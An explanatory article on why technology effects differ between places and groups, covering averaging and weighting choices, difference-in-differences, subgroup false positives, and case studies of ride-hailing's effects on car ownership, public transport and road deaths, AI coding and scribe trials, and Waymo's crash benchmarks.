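# Why the effects of AI deployment differ between places and groups of people

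## What an average effect shows and what it can hide

Studies of a new technology's effects on earnings, health or travel usually report an average over all the people or places in their data. That average can depend heavily on how the researchers calculate it. *The impact of Uber and Lyft on vehicle ownership, fuel economy* (Ward, Michalek and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the companies' arrival raised car registrations per person by 0.7% in the average American urban area, but the same data showed a fall when the researchers grouped the urban areas by state. They suspect that ride-hailing has different effects in different cities. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviewed trials of AI tools in programming and medicine and concluded that average figures misrepresent what any particular user or organisation gains.

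### Effects, and why they differ

The effect of a technology on one person is the difference between how things turn out with it and how they would have turned out without it. Only one of the two happens, so nobody can observe an individual effect. Researchers can estimate the *average effect*, which is the change a technology causes, averaged over all the people or places in a study. When the change varies in size or direction between people or places, the technology has *differing effects*, which researchers call "heterogeneous treatment effects" (the "treatment" is whatever the study tests). An average can hide these differences. A technology that raises the earnings of half the workers in a country by 10% and cuts the earnings of the other half by 10% has an average effect of 0%, the same as a technology that changes nobody's earnings.

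An *effect modifier* is a feature of a person or place, such as income or city size, on which the effect depends. Whether a feature counts as one depends partly on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example with two groups. Without the treatment, the first group averages 5 on some outcome and the second averages 15; with it, they average 10 and 20. Measured as a difference, the effect is 5 in both groups. Measured as a ratio, it differs, because the outcome doubles in the first group and rises by a third in the second. If the treatment and the feature both influence the outcome, the effect must differ on at least one of these scales, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. So the claim that a technology "affects rich and poor areas differently" means little unless it specifies the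 scale.

Effects often differ because of what a place already has. A technology *complements* a worker or service if it makes them more valuable, and *substitutes* for them if it replaces them. Ride-hailing can do either to public transport. A cheap ride to the station makes the train more useful, while a cheap ride across town replaces a bus trip. Ward and colleagues cite earlier studies that support each effect. If ridership rose in some cities and fell in others, the average effect could be near zero even though ridership changed in every city.

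*Access* means that the technology is available in a place, and *use* means how much people there employ it. The two can differ greatly. Lobentanzer describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that gave some doctors an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Those doctors used it in 30 to 34% of visits, and roughly 15% of them never used it. Access to Nabla, one of the two products in the trial, cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5%. If the whole saving came from the roughly one-third of visits in which doctors used the program, the effect of use was around 30%. A hospital whose doctors used the program more often could therefore see a larger effect of access, even if the program was no better.

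### How researchers estimate an average effect

In a *randomized trial*, chance decides who gets the technology, and the researchers compare the average outcomes of the two groups. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, write the comparison as

$$\bar{Y}_1-\bar{Y}_0=\bar{\beta}_1+(\bar{S}_1-\bar{S}_0)$$

The left side is the gap in average outcomes between the people who got the technology and the people who did not. The first term on the right is the average effect on those who got it, and the bracket is the gap between the groups in everything else that influences the outcome. If the trial were repeated many times, random assignment would make the bracket zero on average. In a single trial it will usually be somewhat off zero, though less so in larger trials.

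Those other influences must also stay unrelated to the groups after the draw, and they may not if, for instance, staff treat the two groups differently. Another problem is that some people ignore their assignment. It is sound practice to keep everyone in the group that chance gave them, but the trial then measures the effect of the assignment. *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization* gives the example of diet trials, which measure the effect of being told to eat a diet, though researchers often write as if the trials measured the effect of eating it.

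A trial can estimate the average effect by comparing group averages because the difference between two means equals the mean of the individual differences. This is not true of medians or variances, so a trial cannot show how widely the effects vary or whether the median person gained unless researchers make substantial further assumptions. The estimated average also applies only to the people in the trial, who are rarely a random sample of any larger population.

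Companies rarely pick cities at random when they launch a taxi app. In such cases, researchers often use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in places that got a technology with the change over the same period in places that had not. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) uses Medicaid as its running example. Some states expanded this American public health insurance for people on low incomes in 2014. Between 2013 and 2014, deaths per 100,000 adults under 65 rose by 3.7 in those states and by 6.3 in states that still had not expanded it by 2019. The estimated effect is 3.7 minus 6.3, or 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000 adults under 65.

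That subtraction assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the expansion, the death rate would have changed by the same amount, on average, in both groups of states. It also assumes that the expansion had no effect before it began and none across state borders. Nobody can check parallel trends directly, because nobody can observe what the death rate would have been in the expansion states without the expansion. Researchers look at whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, which helps but can mislead. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) includes a case in which the data passed that check but the difference-in-differences estimate was still biased compared with an experiment's result.

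Most technologies reach different places at different times. Such a *staggered rollout* gives researchers many comparisons to pool. For years they did this with a standard regression that, as Baker and colleagues warn, can return the wrong sign when effects vary. One cause is that some of the comparisons use early adopters as the comparison group for late ones. Suppose a technology has already raised earnings in an early city by 2%, and its effect there grows to 6% over the same years in which a late city gets its first 2%. The early city gains four points in that time and the late city gains two, so the comparison gives an effect of minus two points, although the technology helped both cities. Newer methods avoid these comparisons, but many estimates predate them.

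### One set of effects, several averages

Suppose a tool raises earnings by 4% in every type A place and lowers them by 6% in every type B place. Type A places make up 20% of places but hold 60% of the people.

| Average over | Weight on A | Weight on B | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 | 0% |
| Places | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 6 | −4% |
| People, in a country where 90% live in type A | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 | +3% |

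All three averages are correct. The first is the average change for a person picked at random, which a finance minister would probably want to know. The second is the average change for a place picked at random, which might interest an association of mayors. The third applies to a country where the tool works the same way and only the mix of places is different. No person or place in the example experiences a change of 0, −4 or +3%, so the mayor of a type B town should ignore all three and plan for −6%.

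Using a different average can change the result. If people in type A earn twice as much as people in type B, total earnings in the first country rise by 1.5%, even though the average of everyone's percentage change is zero.

The Medicaid estimate changes in the same way. The figure of 2.6 fewer deaths counts every adult equally, so it describes the average adult in the expanding states. When Baker and colleagues count every county equally, the estimate becomes 0.1 more deaths, which describes the average county. California has 5.4% of the counties in the 2014 expansion group but 27.7% of the adults, so it has much more influence on the first estimate than on the second. Baker and colleagues think the population-weighted estimate is probably more useful for policy. The gap between the two estimates is only weak evidence that the expansion worked better in populous counties. The county estimate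 has a standard error of 3.7 (a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate), so it is consistent with a true value of 2.6 fewer deaths.

Researchers who pool several estimates sometimes choose weights for statistical convenience, giving the most weight to the most precise estimates. According to *Stacked Triple Differences* (2026), two samples from the same population will then generally produce estimates of different averages, which makes it hard to say whom the result describes. The paper recommends reporting results with equal weights, which treat each wave of adoption alike, beside results weighted by the size of each wave, and not as the main result.

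### Why two studies can disagree

When one study finds that a technology raised earnings and another finds that it lowered them, the effect may differ between the places they covered. The researchers may also have studied the same places but weighted them differently, which in the example above is enough to change the average effect from 0 to −4%. They may have measured the technology differently, with one team counting a city as treated from launch day and the other counting how many people used the service. The difference in results may also be due to chance. Only a real difference in effects is a reason to expect different outcomes in different places.

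Even good trials can leave it unclear why AI's effects differ. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers working on their own software projects took 19% longer when they used AI. In an earlier trial, programmers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork finished one standard task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Lobentanzer attributes the gap to the complexity of the tasks and the experience of the programmers. This is plausible, particularly as the less experienced programmers in the Copilot trial gained more. But the trials also used different tools and timed different kinds of work, and two results are not enough to separate these causes. Both trials tested tools that are now well out of date.

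In the trial of AI scribes, Nabla reduced note-writing time by an estimated 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 17.2%. The estimate for the other product, DAX, was a 1.7% reduction, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. These results don't show that one product works and the other does not, because any true reduction between 1.8 and 9.4% lies inside both intervals. To claim a difference, researchers have to test the difference itself, which is the main item in the checklist for subgroup claims in *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*.

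### False differences between subgroups

Chance is most misleading when researchers split their data many ways. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes ISIS-2, a randomized trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with a suspected heart attack. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 without it, a 23% reduction that was very unlikely to be due to chance. The analysts then divided the patients by astrological sign. Aspirin appeared useless for those born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths among patients who took it and 147 among those who didn't, but it seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns.

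By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. With *k* independent tests and no real difference anywhere, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*. That is 14% for three tests, 46% for twelve and 64% for twenty. The simulated trials in *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* gave the same 14% for three irrelevant patient features. A researcher who tested 200 cities separately for the effect of a technology that had none would get about ten false positives on average.

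Subgroup tests also miss differences that exist. The same simulations included one feature that did modify the effect. Even when the treatment's odds ratio in one subgroup was 0.7 times that in the other, the test detected the difference in only 18% of trials. A study that finds no significant difference between rich and poor districts may have been too small to detect one.

Peto offers two partial remedies. Researchers can name one subgroup difference in advance, along with its direction, as some heart-attack trials did when they predicted that clot-dissolving drugs would help more the sooner patients got them. Otherwise, he advises doctors to mostly assume that the overall proportional effect holds in every subgroup, and to remember that patients at low risk have little to gain in absolute terms. That assumption suits aspirin, since there is no reason to think its effect depends on a patient's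 star sign. It is less reliable for a technology that complements what one city has and replaces what another has, because the effect can then reverse between cities for ordinary economic reasons. In such cases it is safer to state beforehand which feature should reverse the effect, and then to look for the pattern in data that didn't suggest it.

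## Ride-hailing, car ownership and public transport

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft run apps that match passengers with nearby drivers, who typically use their own cars. Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010, and by the end of 2017 Uber or Lyft operated in about half of American urban areas. The services mostly reached larger cities first.

### Why theory cannot predict the direction

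Ride-hailing can both add cars to a city and remove them. People who want to drive for Uber may buy a car, or keep one they would have sold, while passengers may give up a car or put off buying one. Registration records show only the net result. Suppose a city has 750,000 cars. If 8,000 drivers each add a car and 3,000 passengers each give one up, registrations rise by 5,000, or 0.7%. With the two numbers swapped, registrations fall by 0.7%. Economic theory doesn't determine which group is larger, and the answer could easily depend on how many people already own a car or need extra income.

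Ride-hailing can replace public transport or bring people to it, sometimes indirectly. Hall, Palsson and Price (2018) point out in *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?* that a commuter may be more willing to take the bus to work if she knows she can get an Uber home when her child falls ill. A family that can order a ride for the occasional awkward journey may also manage with one car and take the train more often. In both cases Uber replaces a few public transport trips but makes many others possible.

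Surveys suggest that ride-hailing replaces some public transport trips and encourages others. Hall and colleagues cite one in which 33% of ride-hailing passengers in San Francisco said public transport was their next best option for the trip they were making. In another, 15% of people who used ride-hailing, car-sharing or bike-sharing said they now rode public transport more. In Uber's data, 25 to 40% of trips in several cities began or ended near a station, but the company acknowledges that it can't tell whether those passengers were catching a train or visiting somewhere nearby.

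### Car registrations in American cities

Ward and colleagues used yearly vehicle registration records for 485 urban areas from 2011 to 2017. Uber or Lyft arrived in 224 of them, most often in 2014. The researchers used difference-in-differences, giving more weight to areas without the services that resembled areas with them in characteristics such as population and income. They also allowed each area its own straight-line trend. The estimated effect is therefore how far registrations departed from an area's trend after Uber or Lyft launched, compared with areas where neither service had.

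On average, registrations per person rose by 0.7% (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.3%), or about 5,000 extra cars in a city of a million people. This result is close to the threshold for statistical significance. An earlier working paper by much the same team (Ward, Michalek and colleagues), *Effects of On-Demand Ridesourcing on Vehicle Ownership, Travel, Energy, and Environmental Outcomes*, reported a p-value of 0.045 for the 0.7% average. Without weights, the p-value rose to 0.062, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. In the published paper, a year-by-year check found no significant change before launch and a significant rise afterwards. But the rise was larger than the main estimate and looked like a smooth climb with no clear step at launch, and the researchers advise caution about it.

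They then estimated a separate effect for each urban area. Registrations fell significantly in 38 of them (17%), rose significantly in 58 (26%), and did not change significantly in the rest. The estimates ranged from an 11.0% fall in Redding, California, to a 15.7% rise in Gainesville, Florida.

If Uber had no effect anywhere, about 11 of the 224 tests would still be significant by chance. The researchers found 96, so ordinary sampling error is not a good explanation. But each city had only one launch, so its estimated "Uber effect" includes anything else that pushed registrations off their trend at about the same time, such as a large employer closing or a state agency changing how it counts cars. The usual significance test does not account for this. The registration data also contain sudden jumps that look like recording errors. The researchers repeated their main analyses without up to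 25 of the most erratic cities to check that these were not driving the results. This check supports the average estimate but does not make the estimate for any one city more reliable.

In Redding, for example, the service arrived in 2016, so the estimate compares two yearly figures with a trend drawn through the previous five. It is also the lowest of 224 noisy estimates, and the most extreme estimates in a large set are usually exaggerated. So the true effect in Redding is probably much closer to zero than −11%, and the true effect in Gainesville is probably much closer to zero than its estimate too. Ward and colleagues treat the city estimates as exploratory and use them mainly to decide which features of a city to examine next.

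### Which kinds of city gained cars

The 58 cities with significant rises tended to be smaller and poorer than the 38 with significant falls, and to have more cars per person, more commuters on public transport and more households without children. The researchers also sorted similar cities into groups and estimated an effect for each group. In their main analysis, every significant group estimate was a rise of 1 to 3%.

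These two exercises suggested six features, which the researchers then tested together by splitting the cities at the median of each. Only two mattered for car ownership. The effect was 0.9 percentage points higher in the half of cities with more cars per person, and 0.9 points lower in the half with faster population growth. For a city in the lower half on the other four features, the estimates work out as follows:

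| | Slower population growth | Faster population growth |
|---|---|---|
| **More cars per person** | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| **Fewer cars per person** | +0.6% | −0.3% |

So the effect on car ownership seems to range from roughly zero to a modest rise, depending on the type of city. This range is much narrower than −11 to +15.7%, and a fall is not well established for any type of city.

Ward and colleagues plausibly explain the growth result by noting that newcomers can decide not to buy a car, whereas established residents have to get rid of one. The result for car-dependent cities is harder to explain. Passengers there probably keep their cars, since they need them for most trips, but would-be drivers are also more likely to own a car already, so they have less reason to buy one. Perhaps drivers buy a newer car because Uber and Lyft require one in some cities, and someone else in the household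 keeps the old one. The researchers could not check this because the registration data don't show who bought the extra cars.

There are also reasons to doubt the pattern itself. The researchers chose the features using the same registration and fuel-economy data they later tested them on, so the final test was not independent. The earlier working paper had reported almost the opposite pattern. The groups with significant rises were large dense cities and a set of small and medium-sized cities, mostly in California and Texas, and both groups had unusually few cars per person. A group named after Riverside, California, showed a 2.2% rise in the working paper, but a group also named after Riverside showed a 2.4% fall in a check attached to the published paper. The two groups may not contain the same cities, and the published analysis used a different sorting method and added the city trends.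 Still, the pattern changed too much between versions for a city to base its plans on it.

### Why the average across states is negative

The same team had previously studied whole states. *Effects of on-demand ridesourcing on vehicle ownership, fuel consumption, vehicle miles traveled* (Ward, Michalek and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the companies' arrival reduced vehicle registrations per person by about 3% between 2005 and 2015 (95% interval 0.7 to 5.5%). The city study found a 0.7% rise, and the two intervals don't overlap.

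The city data also gave a fall when grouped by state, so the data source does not explain the change of sign. Effects that differ between cities could explain it, because the two averages weight cities differently. The city average counts Gainesville about as much as Los Angeles. A state's figure adds up all its cars and people, so California's mostly reflects its biggest cities. If registrations rose in many small cities and fell in a few very large ones, the average effect could be positive across cities and negative across states.

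The city estimates partly fit this explanation, since the cities with significant rises tended to be smaller. But in a direct test of city size, the effect was only 0.6 points lower in the larger half of cities, with a standard error of 0.8, which is consistent with no difference.

The state estimate also has problems. Ward (2020), in *The Energy and Environmental Effects of New and Future Mobility*, a doctoral thesis that contains both studies, explains that a state counted as having Uber as soon as the company operated anywhere in it. By 2015, 90% of states counted, although in the average state only about 21% of residents lived in a city that Uber served. If the entire 3.1% fall had happened among those residents, their registrations would have dropped by around 15%. The 15% is probably too high, because the 21% likely leaves out suburbs that Uber also covered. Ward spreads the fall over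 everyone in urban areas and gets 4.1%, which is still a lot for services that carried about 0.5% of American passenger trips.

When Ward replaced the yes-or-no measure with the share of residents who had access to Uber, he found no robust effect. He prefers the yes-or-no version because he could only approximate where Uber operated within each state, and errors in that approximation could hide a real effect. The comparison group is also weak, because by 2015 only Alaska, Montana, South Dakota, West Virginia and Wyoming were without Uber. Weighting can make these states resemble the others on measured characteristics, but they are a poor guide to what would have happened in New York without Uber. The negative average may therefore come partly from how the state study measured access, and the change of sign is weaker evidence of differing effects than it first appears. A cleaner test would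 keep the cities separate and weight them by population.

Other studies of car ownership disagree too, partly because they cover different people. Ward summarises a survey by Clewlow and Mishra in seven American metropolitan areas, in which 9% of ride-hailing users had got rid of at least one car. Hampshire and colleagues surveyed former passengers in Austin, Texas, after Uber and Lyft left the city in 2016, and found that reported car ownership among them rose by 9%. Both surveys covered only passengers, the people expected to give up cars, so they missed any cars that drivers bought.

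In China, Gong and colleagues estimated that Uber's arrival raised new car registrations by 8%. That figure applies to yearly purchases, while the 0.7% for American cities applies to the total number of cars. Americans buy about 17 million new vehicles a year and have about 240 million registered. If purchases there rose by 8% and nobody scrapped an old car sooner as a result, the increase would add about 1.4 million cars, or 0.6% of the total, in the first year. The Chinese and American city estimates may therefore be closer than they look.

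### Public transport in larger and smaller cities

Hall and colleagues studied monthly passenger numbers at American transit agencies from 2004 to 2015, a period when Uber entered 196 metropolitan areas. They measured Uber's presence by whether UberX, its standard service, had launched in an area, and separately by how often people there searched Google for "Uber", to estimate how much they used it. In the 16 areas where Uber supplied figures, searches closely tracked the number of active drivers per person.

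Launch alone had almost no average effect on passenger numbers (+0.3%, with a standard error of 1.4), but they climbed slowly afterwards and were about 5% higher after two years. Only one of the monthly estimates behind that figure was statistically significant by itself, although the months after launch were significant taken together. Passenger numbers also rose by 1.4% for each standard deviation of extra searching.

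These averages count every agency equally. Uber's launch reduced passenger numbers by 5.9% in metropolitan areas with fewer than about 280,000 people and raised them by 0.8% in larger ones. Passenger numbers also rose by 6.0% at agencies that had fewer than about 82,000 passenger trips a month before Uber existed, but fell by 2.1% at bigger agencies.

One of the regressions includes both city size and agency size, so it gives an estimate for each combination. The estimate for a small agency in a small city is −0.19%. It is 6.65 points higher if the city is large and 8.11 points lower if the agency is large, so the estimate for a small agency in a large city is about 6.5% (−0.19 + 6.65). The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the search measure.

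| City | Agency | Examples | Effect of Uber's launch | Effect per standard deviation of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | McAllen, Texas; Manchester, New Hampshire | +6.5% | +4.2% |
| Small | Small | Springfield, Ohio | −0.2% | +0.8% |
| Large | Large | New York; Nashville; Green Bay | −1.7% | +1.0% |
| Small | Large | Ames, Iowa; Ithaca, New York | −8.3% | −2.5% |

Hall and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain in the top row. A small agency in a large city usually runs few routes at limited times, so its passengers benefit most from a service that fills the gaps. Passengers in large cities also tend to have higher incomes, so more of them can afford to use both Uber and public transport. Uber's minimum fare was typically $5, while the average public transport fare was about $1, so Uber was an expensive replacement for a daily bus ride but a reasonable way to get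 home late at night. They call both explanations speculative because they have no data on individual passengers.

Only the top and bottom rows keep their sign under both measures, so I'd rely only on those two, and with some care. The −8.3% depends on the regression's assumption that the gap between large and small agencies is 8.11 points in every city. Large agencies in small cities are also almost always in university towns, so the bottom row may reflect students more than city size. And splitting at the median puts cities as different in size as New York and Green Bay, Wisconsin, in the same group.

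Google search data also make it hard to attribute all of the 5.9% fall in bus use in smaller cities to Uber. After Uber launched in these places, searches for it rose by only about 0.11 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from zero. A rise of one full standard deviation in searches there was associated with a fall in passenger numbers of just 0.5%. Together, these figures imply a fall of about 0.05%. Google had search data for only 147 of the 196 areas, so the 0.05% and 5.9% estimates cover somewhat different cities, which may account for part of the gap. But something else may also have been reducing bus use in small cities when Uber arrived.

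The search measure has the opposite weakness because it reflects how much people choose to use Uber. If young professionals move into a city, they may both search for Uber and ride the train, so that searches and ridership rise together even if neither causes the other.

When Hall and colleagues weighted agencies by their passenger numbers before Uber, the estimated effect of its launch was −0.8%, with a standard error of 0.7. A few very large agencies carry most of the passengers, so Uber may have helped the typical agency without measurably changing the total number of transit trips in the country.

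### Buses, trains and richer cities

Babar and Burtch (2017), whose working paper Ward and colleagues summarise, found that ride-hailing increased commuter rail use and reduced city bus use on average, though the effects varied between cities. A plausible explanation is that commuter trains cover long distances quickly but often leave passengers a few miles from home, so a short ride to or from the station is valuable, while a car can easily replace a city bus trip.

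Hall and colleagues' average estimates point in the opposite direction. Uber's launch was associated with a 1.9% rise in bus use and a 3.1% fall in train use, though neither change is statistically significant. Each standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with a significant 1.5% rise in bus use and almost no change in train use. The paper's conclusion describes a large positive effect on rail and a negative one on buses, which its average results don't support.

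The results probably conflict partly because the studies counted different services as trains. Hall and colleagues combined all rail, including subways and streetcars, which often serve the same short trips as buses, while Babar and Burtch's result is for commuter rail. Hall and colleagues' rail estimates also rest on only 45 metropolitan areas. In their results, the effect of launch was 7.7 points better for large rail agencies than for small ones, but 4.7 points worse for large bus agencies than for small ones. A study that included more large rail systems, or gave them more weight, could therefore find a gain for trains even if the two studies agreed about every individual system.

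Ward and colleagues later tested public transport as well, with data up to 2017, and found no significant average effect on buses, trains or the total. Their estimate for all trips per person was +0.1%, with a standard error of 1.2. Hall and colleagues found a 5% rise, but their result was close to that of Ward and colleagues when they weighted by passengers. Ward and colleagues added up all the agencies in an urban area, which also gives the biggest agencies the most influence.

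When the London Underground began running later at night, Uber reported more trips during those hours, according to Hall and colleagues. This suggests that some passengers used the two together and that the trains brought customers to Uber, but it doesn't show whether Uber increases train use.

The studies disagree about the role of income. Hall and colleagues suggest that wealthier passengers are one reason why Uber helps public transport in large cities. Ward and colleagues found that the effect on public transport was 5.1 points worse in the richer half of urban areas, and they suggest that people there can afford to switch from the bus to a more convenient ride. The effect was also 2.6 points worse in areas with more childless households, perhaps because childless adults go out more and don't need car seats. The income result is statistically stronger, but it was one of several differences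 that Ward and colleagues tested, and their earlier comparison of groups of similar cities found no significant effect on public transport in any group.

The two studies' numbers could both be right, but their explanations are harder to reconcile. For a large, rich urban area that is in the lower half on the other features, Ward and colleagues' estimates add up to a fall of about 2.4% across all agencies. Hall and colleagues found a fall of 1.7% for large agencies in large cities, which carry most of the passengers, and a rise of 6.5% for small ones. However, they inferred the role of income from city size instead of testing it directly, and large cities differ from small ones in many other ways, including traffic, parking and how often the trains run. Ward and colleagues did test income, but they used the average for everyone in the area, including many people who never take the bus. To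 find out whether richer passengers abandon public transport or combine it with Uber, researchers would need to follow individual passengers before and after the service arrives.

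## Ride-hailing, driverless taxis and road injuries

Ride-hailing can prevent road deaths by giving drunk people another way home, but it can also cause deaths by putting more cars on the road. Some studies of American cities have found more deaths, some fewer and some no change. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers measured ride-hailing in different ways, but the effect could also differ between places. How safe driverless taxis look also depends on which human drivers researchers compare them with.

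### More deaths or fewer

Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, studied 2,970 American towns and cities between 2001 and 2016, of which 1,199 got Uber or Lyft. Using difference-in-differences and launch dates from the two companies, they estimated that ride-hailing raised traffic deaths by about 3%. The estimate was 1.8% without a separate trend for each city and 3.6% with one. Nearly all of the increase came from the largest quarter of cities, where deaths and fatal crashes rose by 6 to 8%. The increase was also concentrated in cities where more people had used public transport before ride-hailing arrived.

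They blame extra driving for the rise in deaths. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the train adds a car trip, and drivers also cover many miles alone. In New York data they cite, an average trip involved 2.8 miles of driving while waiting for a fare, 0.7 miles to the pickup and 5.1 miles with the passenger, so the car had no passenger for about 41% of the distance. In 99 urban areas with traffic data, driving on main roads rose by about 1.6% after ride-hailing launched. That is only about half the rise in deaths, so they suspect that the average quality of driving fell too.

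Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, reached the opposite conclusion with much better data on how much people used Uber. The company gave them monthly trip counts for American census tracts, which have about 4,000 inhabitants each, outside New York City and Seattle. They estimated that Uber, at its 2019 level of use, reduced alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1% and all traffic deaths by 4.0%. These are percentages of deaths in the roughly 37,000 tracts of their main sample, although they present them as reductions for the whole United States. The 4.0% reduction amounts to 494 lives a year, or about 1.4% of all American road deaths.

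### Launch dates are a poor measure of use

Most earlier studies counted a city as having Uber from the day it launched there, which measures access. Anderson and Davis began the same way and then swapped in the number of rides, leaving the rest of the calculation almost unchanged:

$$y_{it}=\beta x_{it}+\gamma_i+\delta_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* records whether neighbourhood *i* had a fatal crash in month *t*. The terms *γ* and *δ* remove permanent differences between neighbourhoods and changes common to all of them in a given month, and *ε* is the remainder. In the first version, *x* is 1 if Uber has launched in the metropolitan area and 0 otherwise. In the second, *x* is a weighted average of the rides that start within ten miles, with closer rides weighted more.

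When they used launch dates, none of their eight estimates was statistically significant. The estimates for all traffic deaths ranged from a 1.9% fall to a 1.1% rise, depending on how many of Uber's earliest cities they included. When they used rides, all five estimates showed a statistically significant reduction in alcohol-related deaths. The estimated reduction was between 4.8% and 7.0%, whether they included every neighbourhood with any Uber activity or only the 10% with the most.

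The results differ because whether Uber has launched in an area is a poor measure of how much people use it. It explained less than 3% of the variation in rides. A nightlife district with thousands of rides counts the same as an outer suburb with a handful, and the district's first month counts the same as its fourth year.

Anderson and Davis also had little chance of detecting the effect from launch dates. Over the whole sample, including months before launch, Uber use averaged only 12% of its 2019 level. If their ride-based estimate is right, launches probably prevented around 1% of alcohol-related deaths in those years, but the launch-date estimate has a standard error of about 2.5%. Studies that rely on launch dates can easily find a rise in one set of cities and a fall in another even when the true effect is the same in both. Anderson and Davis's four launch-date estimates for alcohol-related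 deaths were all negative, though, so those results were more imprecise than contradictory.

Poor crash records can also reverse the estimated effect. Until 2007, the federal database counted a fatal crash as alcohol-related if any occupant or pedestrian was impaired, and from 2008 only if a driver was. Barrios and colleagues show that ride-hailing seems to reduce drunk-driving deaths if the data include the earlier years and the analysis ignores each city's existing trend. When they dropped those years, the estimate changed to an increase in deaths. The new definition does not affect Anderson and Davis's main estimates, which start in 2012.

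### Denser counties

Brazil and Kirk (2020), in *Ridehailing and alcohol-involved traffic fatalities in the United States*, tested whether Uber's effect on traffic deaths differed between areas. They followed the main county of each of the 100 largest metropolitan areas, and all five boroughs of New York, from 2009 to 2017. On average, Uber's availability made no detectable difference to total deaths (+1%, 95% confidence interval −3 to +6%) or to alcohol-related deaths. But in the densest quarter of counties, total deaths were 6% higher and alcohol-related deaths 9% higher when Uber was available. In the least dense quarter, alcohol-related deaths were 7% lower, though this difference was not statistically significant.

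The gap between +9% and −7% is about 2.7 standard errors, if the errors in the two groups are independent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But Brazil and Kirk tested 14 county characteristics, and across that many tests chance alone would produce at least one such gap about 10% of the time.

Brazil and Kirk's results only partly match those of Barrios and colleagues. Both studies found more deaths in heavily urban places. But Barrios and colleagues found that city size and earlier use of public transport mattered, and saw no clear pattern for density. Brazil and Kirk found that, of these three factors, only density mattered. The samples may explain some of this difference, since Brazil and Kirk's counties had about a million residents on average and the typical place in the other study had about 54,500.

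Brazil and Kirk also measured only whether Uber was available, not how much people used it. People in dense counties probably use Uber more, so its launch there would affect safety more, for better or worse, even if each ride had the same effect everywhere. The results therefore can't show whether density changes the effect of each ride or only the number of rides.

### What the ride counts may miss

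Better data on use have not settled the dispute. Barrios and colleagues also ran their analysis with Google searches for Uber and Lyft in place of launch dates, as Hall and colleagues did for public transport, and still found that deaths rose with searches. The searches are only a rough measure of use, because the data cover whole television markets and cannot separate a busy district from a quiet suburb.

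Differences in the effect between places don't easily explain why the studies disagree either. Barrios and colleagues found the rise mainly in large cities, but Anderson and Davis found a fall even in the tenth of neighbourhoods with the most rides, which are presumably concentrated in large cities too.

Comparing whole cities may capture harm that comparing neighbourhoods by number of rides misses. If drivers waiting for fares slow traffic across a city, streets where few people order an Uber can become more dangerous too. Anderson and Davis compare neighbourhoods with more and fewer rides, and their estimate for all deaths also removes any change common to a whole state in a given month. Their results would therefore miss part of any harm spread evenly across a city. Their counts also leave out Lyft, though its bookings were only 6% of Uber's in 2015 and 14% in 2016.

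Daytime deaths provide a partial test of harm from extra traffic, which should matter more during the day because drunk driving is rarer then. Where rides increased, daytime deaths changed by −1.4% (95% interval −5.4% to +2.6%). This result shows no sign of harm from extra traffic but doesn't rule it out and, as before, the test would miss harm that was spread evenly.

Anderson and Davis's result has weak points too. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2021) objects that ride growth was not random across neighbourhoods. Perhaps Uber caught on in neighbourhoods that were getting safer at night anyway, for instance because older drinkers were moving out. Anderson and Davis found no sign that alcohol-related deaths in these neighbourhoods had followed a different trend before Uber existed, which weakens this objection. It is also odd that only 214 of the 494 lives saved were in crashes where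 police recorded a drinking driver. Anderson and Davis suspect that the police miss many drunk drivers, which is plausible but hard to check.

The estimated effect has also changed between versions of the paper. *Ridesharing and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (2021), a draft from two months earlier, put the reduction in all traffic deaths at 2.2%. A later abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), puts it at 5.4% in areas where ride-hailing operates. There is fairly good evidence that Uber prevents some drunk-driving deaths at night, but it is uncertain whether it reduces deaths across a whole city once all the extra driving is included.

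### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done

Waymo runs taxis without a human driver in several American cities. The company logs every mile, so use is easy to measure, but it is hard to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles.

Waymo estimates the human crash rate by taking the number of passenger vehicles in police crash records and dividing it by the miles people drive on similar roads, using data from the counties where it operates and excluding freeways. It counts vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a Waymo crash usually involves only one Waymo. It then multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.47 to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. This correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting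 may differ between cities.

The last step matches the streets. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles that it drives there:

$$B=\sum_c w_c r_c$$

Here *r* is the human crash rate in area *c* and *w* is that area's share of Waymo's mileage. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi company does 80% of its driving downtown, the matched benchmark is 5.2. A fleet with 2 injury crashes per million miles would be 29% below the human average but 62% below the matched benchmark.

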